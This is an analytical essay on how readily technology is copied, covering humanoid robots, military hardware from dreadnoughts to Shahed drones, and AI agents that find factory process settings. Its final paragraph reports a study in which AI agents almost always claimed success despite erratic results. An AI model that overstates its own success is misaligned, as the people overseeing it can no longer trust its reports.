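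Tesla's output in August was similar to AgiBot's average of about 350 robots a week in the first half of the year. Shipment figures don't include these robots because Tesla keeps them. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays a report that Tesla uses most of them for testing, training and data collection. The same report described fragile hands, misaligned parts on the assembly line, and suppliers that couldn't maintain quality in volume. Tesla has installed most of a line designed for a million robots a year, but Musk expects it to take at least a year to reach that rate. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), Musk said the weakest link in the supply chain would determine how many robots Tesla could make.

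China's lead in humanoids is therefore large but recent, and a single American company could reduce it quickly. China's advantage in parts is more durable, since Tesla also buys from Chinese suppliers.

### Separating the body from the control software

A humanoid's software works at several speeds. To keep the robot upright, it may have to adjust 20 to 40 actuators about a thousand times a second. This part has to run on the robot, because even a short network delay could make it fall. Decisions such as which box to pick up are less urgent. For these, many companies use a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Google DeepMind introduced the approach with its RT-2 model.

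The owner of this software can protect it in several ways. It can encrypt the files so that only a key inside the robot's chip unlocks them. It can send regular updates, which leave a stolen copy out of date. It can run the slower part in its own data centre, so that the buyer never has the model. The robot then needs a good connection and simpler software to fall back on.

A determined buyer could still learn something about the control software. Encrypted software has to be decrypted to run, which gives a well-equipped laboratory a chance to extract it. If the model runs remotely, the buyer could record the robot's camera footage and joint movements, then train another model to imitate it. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would produce almost 6 million hours of recordings a year. It is uncertain how well the imitation would work in situations that the recordings don't include.

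Control software also depends on the robot's body, so a model that learned to walk with one set of gears may stumble with gears that are looser or have more friction. A manufacturer that stole both the mechanical design and the software would probably have to retrain the software for its own copies, although it would need much less data than if it started from scratch.

### Whether withholding the software would protect the leader

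For now, software limits what humanoids can do more than the supply of robot bodies does. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, said humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that many demonstrations rely on a person controlling the robot remotely. Unitree told investors that it had not yet used its own general-purpose AI model in its products on a large scale.

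If the leader's AI solved this problem and the manufacturer's didn't, secrecy would be very valuable. Suppose the manufacturer has twice as many robots, but each does half as much work as one of the leader's. The two countries then get the same amount of work done. If the manufacturer's software improves until each robot does 80% as much as one of the leader's, the manufacturer gets 1.6 times as much work done as the leader. The leader therefore needs a large and lasting advantage in software to make up for having fewer robots.

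Public releases make such an advantage harder to keep. In 2024 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that anyone can download and adapt. Its success rate across 29 tasks was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of a closed Google DeepMind model about seven times its size. Nvidia and Unitree have also released models for humanoids. A government could order its companies to stop publishing, but it couldn't recall models that rivals had already downloaded.

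OpenVLA caught up with one early model on mostly simple tasks, such as moving objects on a table. Public models may still fall behind the best private ones, especially if AI systems start to do much of the research. Chinese companies also depend on American tools to develop their own software. MERICS found that most of the major ones work with Nvidia's products, and Unitree trains its robots in Nvidia's simulator. Withholding a finished robot model would achieve less if Nvidia kept selling rivals the means to make another. Whether Nvidia can keep doing so is partly a matter for export controls.

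A manufacturer might also overtake the leader by collecting more data. Chatbots learned from text that was already on the internet, but there is no comparable collection of data on robots gripping, pushing and dropping things. Grant-Chapman and colleagues argue that Chinese companies have a decisive lead in gathering such data because they have put more robots to work. They don't measure how much data the companies have, and a large fleet doesn't necessarily produce much useful data. Unitree, which shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, said it hadn't collected real-world data on a large scale by the end of that year.

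The value of the data robots collect also depends on what they do. More than 300 of AgiBot's robots entertain and guide visitors at a theme park in southern China, and another 100 work as shopping guides in ASDA stores. These robots may learn a lot about moving through crowds but little about assembling a gearbox. Other AgiBot robots inspect tablets at a factory in Nanchang, and the company has built centres where robots practise in different settings. Data from the factory and the centres is probably more valuable for the factory work that would matter in an industrial explosion.

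The leader can build practice centres too. Tesla has no fleet of working robots to supply data as its cars do, so it plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. SemiAnalysis says Google once ran 14 robot arms for 3,000 hours to learn reliable grasping. Ten thousand robots could do the same amount of practice in under five hours. The leader would still need to build those robots, but far fewer than it would take to match the manufacturer's whole industry.

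Withholding software could therefore protect the leader for some time, perhaps long enough to matter if robots start doubling in number every year. But it is unlikely to give the leader a permanent advantage over a rival with capable AI researchers, many robots and plenty of factories to test them in.

### Whether good designs move to where the suppliers are

Engineers rarely get a machine right the first time. They build a prototype, test it, change the design and order new parts. Engineers with nearby suppliers wait less between rounds, so they might overtake a better design team that gets its parts from another continent. In that case, the manufacturing country would eventually produce the best designs as well as the most robots.

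SemiAnalysis supports this with the story of GoPro, a Californian camera company that launched a drone called Karma in 2016. GoPro sent its designs to factories in Asia and waited several weeks for each new version. Its competitor DJI was based in Shenzhen and could get almost any part within hours. DJI's drone was slightly cheaper, flew 50% longer on a battery and could avoid obstacles. GoPro had to recall the Karma after some of the drones lost power in flight.

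This is one anecdote, and it has other explanations. DJI had years of experience with drones, while the Karma was GoPro's first. GoPro also used Chinese factories, but its designers lacked contact with them. Grant-Chapman and colleagues agree that nearby suppliers help robot companies get parts quickly and cheaply, but the figure they cite, from SemiAnalysis, measures cost rather than speed. Better evidence would compare the time between prototypes at similar companies with nearby and distant suppliers.

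The broader evidence is mixed. China's share of solar patent applications rose as production moved there, and Chinese state media reported that the country held about two-thirds of the world's robotics patents in 2024. Government support could have increased both patenting and production. But Apple still designs its phones in California after almost two decades of making them in China, and Soviet machines alone didn't make Chinese steel plants more inventive. Running a factory doesn't seem to lead to invention without people who know how to learn from it.

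AI could make it more important for robot makers to be near their suppliers. Suppose a team needs two weeks to design and test each version of a robot hand. It can complete about 23 versions a year if parts arrive in two days, but only about nine if they take four weeks. If AI cuts design and testing to two days, a team with nearby suppliers can complete about 91 versions a year, while a team with distant suppliers can complete about 12. The first team goes from completing about 2.6 times as many versions as the second to 7.5 times as many, because the second team now spends nearly all its time waiting for parts.

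An AI that accurately predicted how a hand will wear would need fewer prototypes. The leader can also shorten the wait without matching the manufacturer's total capacity, because it needs only workshops that can make a few dozen gears quickly, which is far easier than making millions cheaply. Tesla has gone further by putting its production line in Fremont, California, and is still changing the design as it learns from the first robots.

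Nearby suppliers are likely to matter most for actuators and hands, which engineers have to build and break many times. They matter less for control software, since a team can train a model far from any gear factory if it has enough computing power and data from robots.

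## Weapons: from stealth fighters to cheap drones

Some weapons are harder to copy than most products because small flaws matter more in them. A robot with a slightly worse gearbox can still carry boxes, but a stealth fighter with a slightly worse surface may show up on an enemy's radar. China's counterpart to the American F-22 fighter entered service 12 years after the original, even though China's hackers had taken a huge amount of data on American stealth aircraft. Russia, by contrast, was building an Iranian attack drone about a year after first using one.

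### How complexity protects a weapon

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who also worked on the study of ASML's lithography machines, argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that imitating a foreign weapon saves time and money only under two conditions. The imitator must have the laboratories, test equipment and experienced people to make use of a foreign design, which the paper calls *absorptive capacity*. It must also acquire the original producer's know-how before the weapon is obsolete. In their view, both conditions are much harder to meet now because weapons are so much more complex. They disagree with the long-held assumption among scholars of international relations that weapons technology spreads easily because an imitator can skip the research and the dead ends.

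A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s, and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew even faster. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 had 1.7 million in 2006, and the F-35 had 5.6 million in 2015.

These numbers matter because parts interfere with each other. Among *n* parts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or about 45,000 for an aircraft with 300 parts and 45 billion for one with 300,000. (The brothers call this growth exponential, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of parts.) Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. For example, a perfect component can corrode because of the metal next to it. Software has a similar problem. *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (2018) cites an error rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code,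 which it calls relatively small. At that rate, the F-22's software would have about 10,000 defects and the F-35's about 33,000.

The other difficulty is precision. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's low visibility to radar. In the First World War, carmakers could build aircraft engines and tanks with the machines and skills they already had, and Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. Modern military engines need machine tools more precise than any civilian company owns, so most of a country's factories couldn't switch to building fighters.

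An American spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to produce them. The Soviet Union could use the design only after it bought suitable machines in the 1980s from Toshiba in Japan, with Norwegian controls, in breach of Western export rules.

Hiring people helps less than it used to, because no one person knows how the whole weapon works. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth fighter, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. Even a whole team may not be enough without an industry to support it. *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter* describes three countries that brought in German design teams and still failed to develop a successful jet fighter.

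The original producer can lose the knowledge too. American nuclear weapons engineers once needed to remake a material nicknamed Fogbank, which their predecessors had produced in the 1980s. Few records of the process survived, and almost all the experienced staff had left. Remaking it took ten years and more than $90 million. A 2017 study estimated that restarting F-22 production, six years after it stopped, would cost $10 billion. This is weaker evidence, since much of that money would presumably go on tooling and suppliers rather than on relearning how to build the plane.

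### Germany's battleships and China's fighter

The 2019 article's two main cases are a fast imitation and a slow one. In 1906 Britain commissioned the *Dreadnought*, a battleship with steam turbines and a main battery of only big guns, which made every earlier battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships. Its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had also obstructed German research on turbines, and its shipyards kept drawing obsolete designs until late 1905, although they had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903.

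Germany nevertheless caught up in three to five years. Its first dreadnoughts had the older piston engines, but by 1910 or 1911 German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines. Six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British armour. When the two fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets.

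China started work on a stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s, and it had far more help. Hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs for stealth fighters. China obtained the wreck of an F-117 shot down over Serbia in 1999, and Russia licensed it to build an earlier fighter, the Su-27, and trained its workers. The J-20 entered service in 2017, after about 20 years. The F-22 had taken about as long, so copying seems to have saved China very little time.

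It didn't save much money either. The article cites an estimate of $100–120 million for each J-20, against $143 million for an F-22. That makes the Chinese aircraft 16–30% cheaper (the brothers say 14–20%, which doesn't match their figures), and some of the difference must come from lower Chinese wages.

Engines gave the most trouble. A fighter's engine has to survive extreme heat and stress for hundreds of hours, and a difference of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can matter. The engines in China's own version of the Su-27 at one point needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with 400 for the Russian aircraft. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. In 2015 the engine it wanted for the J-20 exploded in a ground test, and three years later its engineers reportedly still didn't know why.

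Two cases can't show that complexity made the difference, because the two countries also differed in wealth and industry. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial countries, with steel and chemical industries at least as good as Britain's. China in the late 1990s was poor and had only built fighters to Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s. A rich country with good engineers might have copied the F-22 much faster. The brothers' best answer to this objection is Japan, which in the 1980s and 1990s was rich, excelled at high technology and had decades of help from American arms companies. Its F-2 fighter, based on the American F-16, was no better than the F-16 and cost at least twice as much.

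### The critics

The political scientist Robert Farley wrote in *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the argument had huge implications for theories about rising powers, which mostly assume that military technology spreads smoothly. But he objected that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else.

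The brothers replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, published in The Diplomat, that second-best weapons may be worth little. Fighters and submarines compete directly with the enemy's radar and sonar, so the final improvements matter most and cost the most. The brothers also found the slow spread of stealth remarkable. A Soviet physicist published the basic theory in 1962, yet 30 years after the first American stealth aircraft entered service, no other country had a bomber like the B-2 or a fighter like the F-22.

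This reply understates how strong Farley's point is for a contest between a leader and a large manufacturer. Most countries with an air force have no stealth fighter, so a Chinese one that loses to the F-22 might still beat nearly everything else in Asia.

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, argued before the article appeared that specific technologies aren't hard to copy, and that military technology could become "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. He and Shahryar Pasandideh challenged the brothers' argument in *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange in the journal that published the article. The disagreement with Horowitz is partly about which technologies will matter. Gilli and Gilli reply that stealth and the software that merges data from many sensors often have no commercial use, and that autonomous weapons will become as complex as manned ones. If future wars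 depend more on cameras, batteries and phone chips, Horowitz's view fits better.

The brothers argued that China was competing with the United States on American terms and losing. Another possible objection is that China wasn't trying to build an F-22, since a fighter for the western Pacific needs a long range and might never have to win a close dogfight. The brothers rejected a version of this objection, arguing that the J-20 wasn't a cheaper aircraft designed for different tactics, because it had no cannon and its engines were too weak for close combat.

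When Franz-Stefan Gady interviewed the brothers about the article, he asked why China should copy a $13 billion American aircraft carrier when an anti-ship missile costs at most a little over a million dollars. Of the objections to the article, this one has held up best. Mauro Gilli agreed that counter-weapons are often much cheaper, but pointed out that China was building carriers, fighters and submarines anyway, which suggested that it didn't think missiles were enough.

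### What has happened to the J-20 since

In November 2018, three of the four J-20s at China's main airshow, in Zhuhai, flew with Russian engines. At the 2021 show, China presented a version with Chinese engines (Li, 2026, *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S stealth*). Observers first saw prototypes of an upgraded model, the J-20A, in late 2022 (Newdick, 2026, *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*). The J-20A appeared at a Beijing parade in September 2025 and flew at Zhuhai on December 4, 2026, in a rehearsal for this year's show.

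China had always wanted the powerful WS-15 engine for the aircraft. Jutarnji list's *FOTO Analitičari su ovo dugo čekali* (2026) still treats the switch to it, and the pace at which upgraded fighters reach combat units, as the key unknowns. China's carrier fighter, the J-15, was so underpowered in 2019 that it could only take off from a carrier with half its fuel or half its missiles, and Chinese media called it a "flopping fish". A newer version, the J-15T, now also has Chinese engines in place of Russian ones, according to Lenta.ru's *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили* (2026).

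China has also built its fighters in quantity. The United States stopped making F-22s after fewer than 200. China had already produced some 160–200 J-20s by 2022, according to TWZ's *China's J-20 Isn't a Dominating Aircraft, USAF General Says*, and Newdick describes the fleet as still growing at an impressive pace. (The United States has built far more F-35s, so it remains well ahead in stealth fighters overall.)

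China is no longer only following, either. Since late 2024 it has been flying the J-36, a large, tailless stealth aircraft that doesn't closely resemble anything in American service. *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights* (Trevithick, 2026) found that the aircraft's builders were still refining the design in September. The J-36 doesn't prove that China has overtaken the United States, since the US Air Force says it flew secret test aircraft years earlier, but such an aircraft would be unlikely if China's industry could only copy.

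It is much harder to tell how good these aircraft are. An American general said in 2022 that he didn't think the J-20 was "a dominating aircraft". Asia Times points out that no outside source has confirmed a Chinese stealth aircraft in combat, and argues that China can't really know whether its stealth works against American radar. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports that Derek Ecklebe, an American Air Force analyst, thinks China has misunderstood why American stealth succeeds. He sees the technology as only one part of a way of fighting that also depends on everything flying around the stealth aircraft. All three views come from the American side or lean towards it, but the lack of combat evidence is a fact.

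Gilli and Gilli were right that China couldn't catch up quickly or cheaply by copying, and they never claimed it was bound to fail. The J-20 lagged the F-22 by 12 years, and China needed even longer to power its fighters with its own engines. But their more pessimistic remarks about Chinese engines look dated. A lack of know-how and experience slowed China down only until it acquired them.

### The bomber that Stalin copied from a specimen

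The Soviet Union copied an American bomber much more quickly in the 1940s, without any blueprints. In 1944, during the war against Japan, three American B-29s, the most advanced bombers in the world, landed in the Soviet Far East. The Soviet Union was still neutral towards Japan and kept all three. In mid-1945 Stalin told the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, used another for test flights and training, and left the third whole for reference.

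The first Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, flew in May 1947, about two years after the order. The B-29 had roughly 105,000 parts, and about 900 factories and institutes worked on reproducing them. Many had to learn to make things new to Soviet industry, including alloys, plastics, tyres, radar and the remote controls for the guns.

Measurements were a problem from the start because American mills rolled aluminium sheet to fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills worked in millimetres. One common thickness was a sixteenth of an inch, or 1.5875 millimetres. Rounding up everywhere would have made the aircraft too heavy to reach its range, and rounding down would have made it too weak. The engineers had to recalculate the strength of the structure and choose a thickness for each part. The finished aircraft was only about 1% heavier than the original.

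Stalin had demanded an exact copy, so engineers copied American choices even when they didn't know the reasons for them, a little like Intel's rule for new chip factories. The main exceptions were parts for which Soviet industry already had something suitable. The Tu-4 had Soviet cannons, and its engines were a Soviet design from a bureau that had built American Wright engines under licence in the 1930s. So even this copy relied partly on knowledge that a foreign company had sold legally years before.

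The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of Boeing's B-29 bomber, shows that a specimen can sometimes be enough to copy a weapon. Tupolev built a plane that flew well without any explanation from Boeing. But he led one of the best design bureaus in the country, had the whole of Soviet industry at his disposal and didn't need to worry about cost. The B-29 was also simple enough that engineers could see how most of it worked by taking it apart, because it depended on the shape of its parts rather than on software.

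The Tu-4 was nearly obsolete when it entered service in 1949. Over Korea, Soviet-built MiG-15 jet fighters shot down so many B-29s that the Americans stopped flying them by day in late 1951, and the Tu-4 would have fared no better against American jets. The MiG-15 was itself partly a copy, since its engine came from a Rolls-Royce design that Britain had sold to Moscow after the war. The Soviet Union built more than 800 Tu-4s before production ended in 1952.

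The effort was still useful. A Tu-4 dropped a Soviet atomic bomb in a 1951 test, and the aircraft could have reached Western Europe, or the United States on a one-way flight. The factories where workers learned to make its parts later built the jet bombers that replaced it.

### An Iranian drone that nearly anyone could build

Unlike the F-22, the Shahed-136 is a cheap, slow propeller drone that flies to a preset target and explodes there. It had much more influence than Iran's earlier attempt to copy a far more sophisticated drone, the American RQ-170, after one came down on Iranian territory in 2011. Gilli and Gilli wrote in 2018 that there was no evidence Iran had reproduced anything except the frame, and that the model on display even lacked landing gear. Iran did fly a drone of that shape into Israel in February 2018, where a helicopter shot it down.

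Russia began using Shahed drones against Ukraine in September 2022. It soon agreed to pay Iran about $1.75 billion for help producing 6,000 of them in Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. According to leaked documents, workers there would first assemble Iranian kits, then make the airframes, and eventually produce almost the whole drone. The price comes to about $290,000 per drone, several times most estimates of what one costs to make. Some of the money presumably paid for training and speed.

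Most public figures on production come from Ukrainian officials, who can count wreckage but have to estimate output.

| Date | Russian output | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 2,700 in the year | Shahed-type drones from Alabuga |
| January–September 2024 | About 5,800 in nine months | Shahed-type drones from Alabuga |
| Mid-2025 | About 2,700 a month | Attack drones, not counting a similar number of decoys |
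| January 2026 | About 400 a day | All Shahed types |

Average monthly output therefore rose about twelvefold between 2023 and mid-2025. The figure for January 2026 would be about 12,000 a month, but it may include decoys, so it isn't directly comparable with the row above it.

By the summer of 2025, Ukrainian intelligence estimated that about 90% of the steps in producing the drones took place in Russia. This estimate doesn't measure the share of parts that were Russian. Ukrainian investigators kept finding foreign electronics in the wreckage, and Russia bought engines and other components from China. Russia had also changed the design, for example to make the drones harder to jam, and needed Iran less and less.

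The United States, which has the world's most advanced arms industry, then also copied the Shahed, a drone from heavily sanctioned Iran. In July 2025 the Pentagon showed a drone called LUCAS, which the Arizona company SpektreWorks developed after American engineers studied a captured Shahed. Each LUCAS costs about $35,000. US forces in the Middle East announced their first squadron in December 2025 and first used the drones in combat in February 2026, against Iran.

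The design spread because it is easy to manufacture. Nearly all the parts are ordinary commercial goods or close to them, and a builder who can't get one can usually find a substitute. No pilot's life depends on the drone, and it has to work for only one flight. If one in five drones fails on the way, the attacker can make up for it by launching 25% more. Gilli and Gilli give the contrasting example of the single-engine F-35, for which even a 0.1% chance of engine failure would be too high.

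Mauro Gilli told Gady in 2019 that the debate about drone warfare had almost completely faded. He argued that drones were vulnerable to simple countermeasures, harder to develop than people thought, and dependent on communication networks that most countries lacked. That was a reasonable description of the large, remotely piloted drones of the time. Ukraine also stops most of the Shaheds Russia launches. But a drone that flies to fixed coordinates depends much less on a network, and Russia can accept losing most of them if some get through and Ukraine has to use more expensive missiles to stop the rest.

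### Comparing the four copies

| | Germany: dreadnoughts | Soviet Union: Tu-4 | China: J-20 | Russia: Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the copier had | General knowledge of the ship, some British equipment | Three complete aircraft | Stolen data, a wreck, Russian training and parts | Kits, files and training from the owner |
| Complexity | Large but mostly mechanical | About 105,000 parts | Hundreds of thousands of parts, millions of lines of code | Low |
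| Precision needed | High for guns and turbines | High for its time | Extreme for engines and surfaces | Low for most parts |
| Cost of one failure | A ship and its crew | An aircraft and its crew | An aircraft and its pilot | One cheap drone |
| Value of numbers | High, but each ship was expensive | Moderate, and higher with atomic bombs | High only if quality is close | Very high |
| Time taken | 3–5 years | 2 years to first flight, 4 to service | 12 years behind the F-22 | About a year |

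The amount of information the copier had doesn't explain these differences well. China had far more data on the F-22 than Germany had on the *Dreadnought*, yet took much longer. *Chinese Cyber Espionage* (Ellis, 2015) likewise concluded that most of China's modern weapons came mainly from purchases, its own research and traditional spying rather than hacking. Complexity and precision explain the differences better, though cooperation matters too. Russia might have needed much longer to copy the Shahed from wreckage alone.

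Numbers need a closer look, since the manufacturer's main advantage is that it can build more. The engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of this during the First World War. Suppose every aircraft on both sides can shoot at any enemy aircraft. The larger side then does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, so it benefits from its numbers twice. In the model, each side's strength is

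*S* = *q* × *N*²

where *N* is the number of aircraft and *q* is how quickly each one destroys enemies. A leader with half as many fighters needs each to be four times as effective just to break even. If instead both sides send drones at fixed targets such as power stations, the damage is roughly proportional to *q* × *N*, and twice as effective is enough.

Real battles fit Lanchester's formula badly, because commanders hide, retreat and choose when to fight. Stealth partly offsets the advantage of numbers, because enemies can't shoot at an aircraft they can't find, however many of them there are. This is one reason a leader with fewer factories might prefer complex weapons.

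### Which weapons would an AI design?

A leader could ask its AI to design a small number of aircraft, submarines or missiles that nobody else can match, such as a better F-22. The weapon could depend on materials, sensors and software that only the leader's own industry can produce. Stolen files would then be of little use to the manufacturer for some years, and its ordinary factories couldn't help much. But the leader's own industry would have to build the weapon. American fighter projects have taken about 20 years with human engineers, and even if an AI finished the drawings in a week, the project would still have to wait for test flights and new tooling.

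The AI might also conclude that the leader needs a better version of the Shahed drone. Cheap drones are quick to test, allied countries could produce them, and a long war uses up huge numbers of them. But Chinese factories could also build a design that suits factories in Poland or Japan. Every attack would also leave downed drones in enemy territory, so the design would be hard to keep secret even if nobody stole the files. If the manufacturing country could copy the drone in a year and then build several times as many, the leader would have improved its rival's arsenal more than its own.

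The leader could try to avoid this choice by putting clever software into a simple body. A drone that recognises targets, avoids defences and coordinates with others might be several times as effective as a copy that only flies to fixed coordinates. The manufacturer could copy the body within months and still lack the software, which matters most. But the drone would have to carry the software on board in case the enemy jammed its communications, so encryption and frequent updates would protect the software only for a time, as with robots.

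Gilli and Gilli expected autonomy to make weapons even harder to imitate, because it adds so much software to integrate and test. They also thought AI could only complement the experience and intuition of weapons designers, not replace it. That judgement dates from 2019 and deserves little weight now. If AI can do both the drawings and the integration, complexity will no longer protect the leading country from rivals with good enough AI, and the remaining obstacles will be obtaining test ranges, machine tools and materials.

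A leading country would probably want both stealth fighters and cheap drones, as the United States does today with the F-35 and LUCAS. Keeping an engine or a stealth coating secret can preserve an advantage for a decade or more. With a cheap drone, the advantage may last only a few months, and the country might do better to share the design with its allies at once and compete on how many they can build together.

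## Whether AI can supply the missing factory knowledge

Many copiers lacked knowledge that people usually learn from each other. CXMT hired engineers from Samsung and Suntech hired Australian specialists to fill this gap, while the Chinese steel plants whose Soviet trainers never arrived fell further behind for decades. If an AI could teach the same knowledge, a rival with stolen files might no longer need these experts. But the leader could use the same AI to run kinds of factory it has little experience with.

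To replace an experienced process engineer, an AI would have to write down what skilled workers do, find machine settings by experiment, and guide people who have never done the work. AI agents can already find settings for some processes if they have a machine to experiment on. There is less evidence that they can record or teach factory skills, and much of that evidence doesn't come from factories.

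### Writing down what experts know

Ordinary written instructions can be very valuable to a country that didn't have them. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, studied Japan in the Meiji era (1868–1912), when the government paid for the translation of Western technical books on a huge scale. They used library catalogues in 33 languages to estimate that 84% of all technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian.

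Japanese didn't have words for many of the things these books described. Ishikawa Masatatsu, who set up Japan's first cotton-spinning mill, had to wait a year for someone to translate an English book on spinning into Dutch, which he could read. The government published English–Japanese dictionaries in 1862 and 1871, which gave translators a common set of new words. By 1890 there were more technical books in Japanese than in any language except English and French. The share of manufactured goods in Japan's exports tripled between 1883 and 1896, to around 60%.

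Many other things changed in Japan at the time, so Juhász and her co-authors compared industries. They collected 460 English technical manuals and measured how closely each industry's manuals matched summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Their measure, cosine similarity, treats each text as a list of word frequencies. It is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. Textiles scored high and charcoal low, because British inventions had done much more for textile makers than for charcoal makers.

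If the books helped, high-scoring industries should have grown faster once people could read about the inventions, and they did. An industry that scored one standard deviation higher increased its exports 12 percentage points a year faster between 1880 and 1910, and its productivity 1.2 points faster. In Japan, this pattern appeared only from about 1890. On average, it didn't appear in regions without many technical books in their own language.

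This is good evidence that written knowledge matters, but Japan's government also hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers. One of its purchasing agents had recommended bringing home an instructor ("a live machine") with each machine it bought. Juhász and her colleagues point out that this hiring peaked by 1875, well before manufacturing exports took off. The instructors could still have contributed, since a student they taught in 1875 might not have been running a mill until the late 1880s.

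AI has made this kind of translation almost free, so a manufacturer that steals files in another language can read them at once. Recovering knowledge that nobody wrote down is harder. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could infer it from experts' behaviour. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 320 conversations in which a pupil made a maths mistake, along with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's. The model wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow.

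The researchers then asked 456 people who had never tutored maths to respond to pupils' mistakes. On a ten-point scale, those without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts, and those who read steps taken from interviews with four experts scored 0.43 points below. Those who read the steps GPT-4o had inferred from the conversations did about as well as the experts.

GPT-4o also did the scoring, though, and the inferred steps mostly made the replies sound more caring. Those replies weren't clearly more useful than the ones based on the interviews. For factories, the more important result may be that GPT-4o needed a record of experts at work, since its steps were no better than the experts' own account when it hadn't seen the conversations.

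A company that wanted to do the same for furnace operators would need recordings of them at work. Operators also respond to colours, sounds and smells that a transcript leaves out. A camera above Collins's laser would have shown the frame that held up the capacitor, but an AI might have needed footage of lasers that failed to tell that the frame mattered.

### Finding settings by experiment

Process engineers also learn by changing a machine's settings and seeing what happens. In 2023 Lam Research, an American maker of chipmaking machines, published the results of a contest between engineers and algorithms. They had to find settings for a plasma, an electrically charged gas, that would etch a deep, narrow hole in a layer of silicon dioxide. There are potentially trillions of combinations of pressure, power, gas flow and temperature, and engineers typically test about a hundred.

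Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues ran the contest on a simulator because each test on a real wafer costs over $1,000 (*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, 2023). They charged players $1,000 for each recipe (a full set of settings) and another $1,000 for each batch of recipes. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

The best of six professional engineers reached the target for $105,000. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones for the same progress. The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. They started without any information about plasmas and wasted many tests on hopeless recipes. Only 13 of their 300 attempts beat the best engineer's cost, and one that the researchers allowed to continue cost $739,000.

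The cheapest method was to let the engineer start and an algorithm finish, at a median cost of $52,000. Handing over too early left the algorithm with too little information, while handing over too late meant the engineer had already spent money on slow fine-tuning that the algorithm did better. Kanarik and colleagues concluded that human expertise would remain essential for the foreseeable future. That was reasonable for algorithms with no knowledge of physics, but language models are trained on textbooks, and by 2026 they were choosing recipes themselves.

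One such agent works on the masks used to print chips. Light distorts small shapes, so engineers alter the mask to compensate, using software that follows a recipe. The agent in *VPEvolve* (2026) reads the process manuals and the measured errors, changes the recipe and tests the result. It then records lessons in a "Skill Bank", with the evidence for and against each one. On both chip layers tested, its largest error was smaller than that of any of seven other methods. But the agent was working with commercial mask-correction software, so a failed attempt used up computing time rather than a wafer.

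In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on a real machine at a joint institute of Zhejiang University and the University of Illinois. They used Anthropic's Claude models to make a mirror from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, similar to the mirrors in an EUV machine but simpler. Each pair had to be 6.85 nanometres thick, give or take 3%. The agent wrote the recipe after being given each material's growth rate from the laboratory's records.

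The pairs in the first mirror were 20% off. The error fell to 2.26% after the agent saw measurements of it, and to 0.79% after another round. The first failure is surprising because the recorded rates implied layer times within half a second of those in a recipe that had worked before. The laboratory had since changed its control software, but nobody ran a human-written recipe on the new software, so it is unclear what went wrong.

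This result suggests that stolen settings may well fail on another machine, since recorded settings may not work even in the laboratory they came from. But the agent needed only two rounds of measurement to correct them, so a rival with roughly the right settings, a similar machine and a good way to measure the product might get them working quickly.

However, a mirror is much simpler to make than a chip, and people still had to help. They made the measurements and changed the agent's instructions seven times, in three cases to add process knowledge that was missing from the records. The equipment also failed to carry out a command it had accepted, without reporting an error, so a power supply stayed off when it should have been on.

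Agents can also be poor judges of their own success. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) tested them on atomic layer deposition, which builds up a thin film with repeated pulses of gas. The agents almost always reported success, and the film's growth was close to the target, but pulse lengths varied widely between attempts, even from the same starting point. Pulses that are too long can still produce a good film, so the variation might not matter in a laboratory, but long pulses would waste gas and machine time in a factory.

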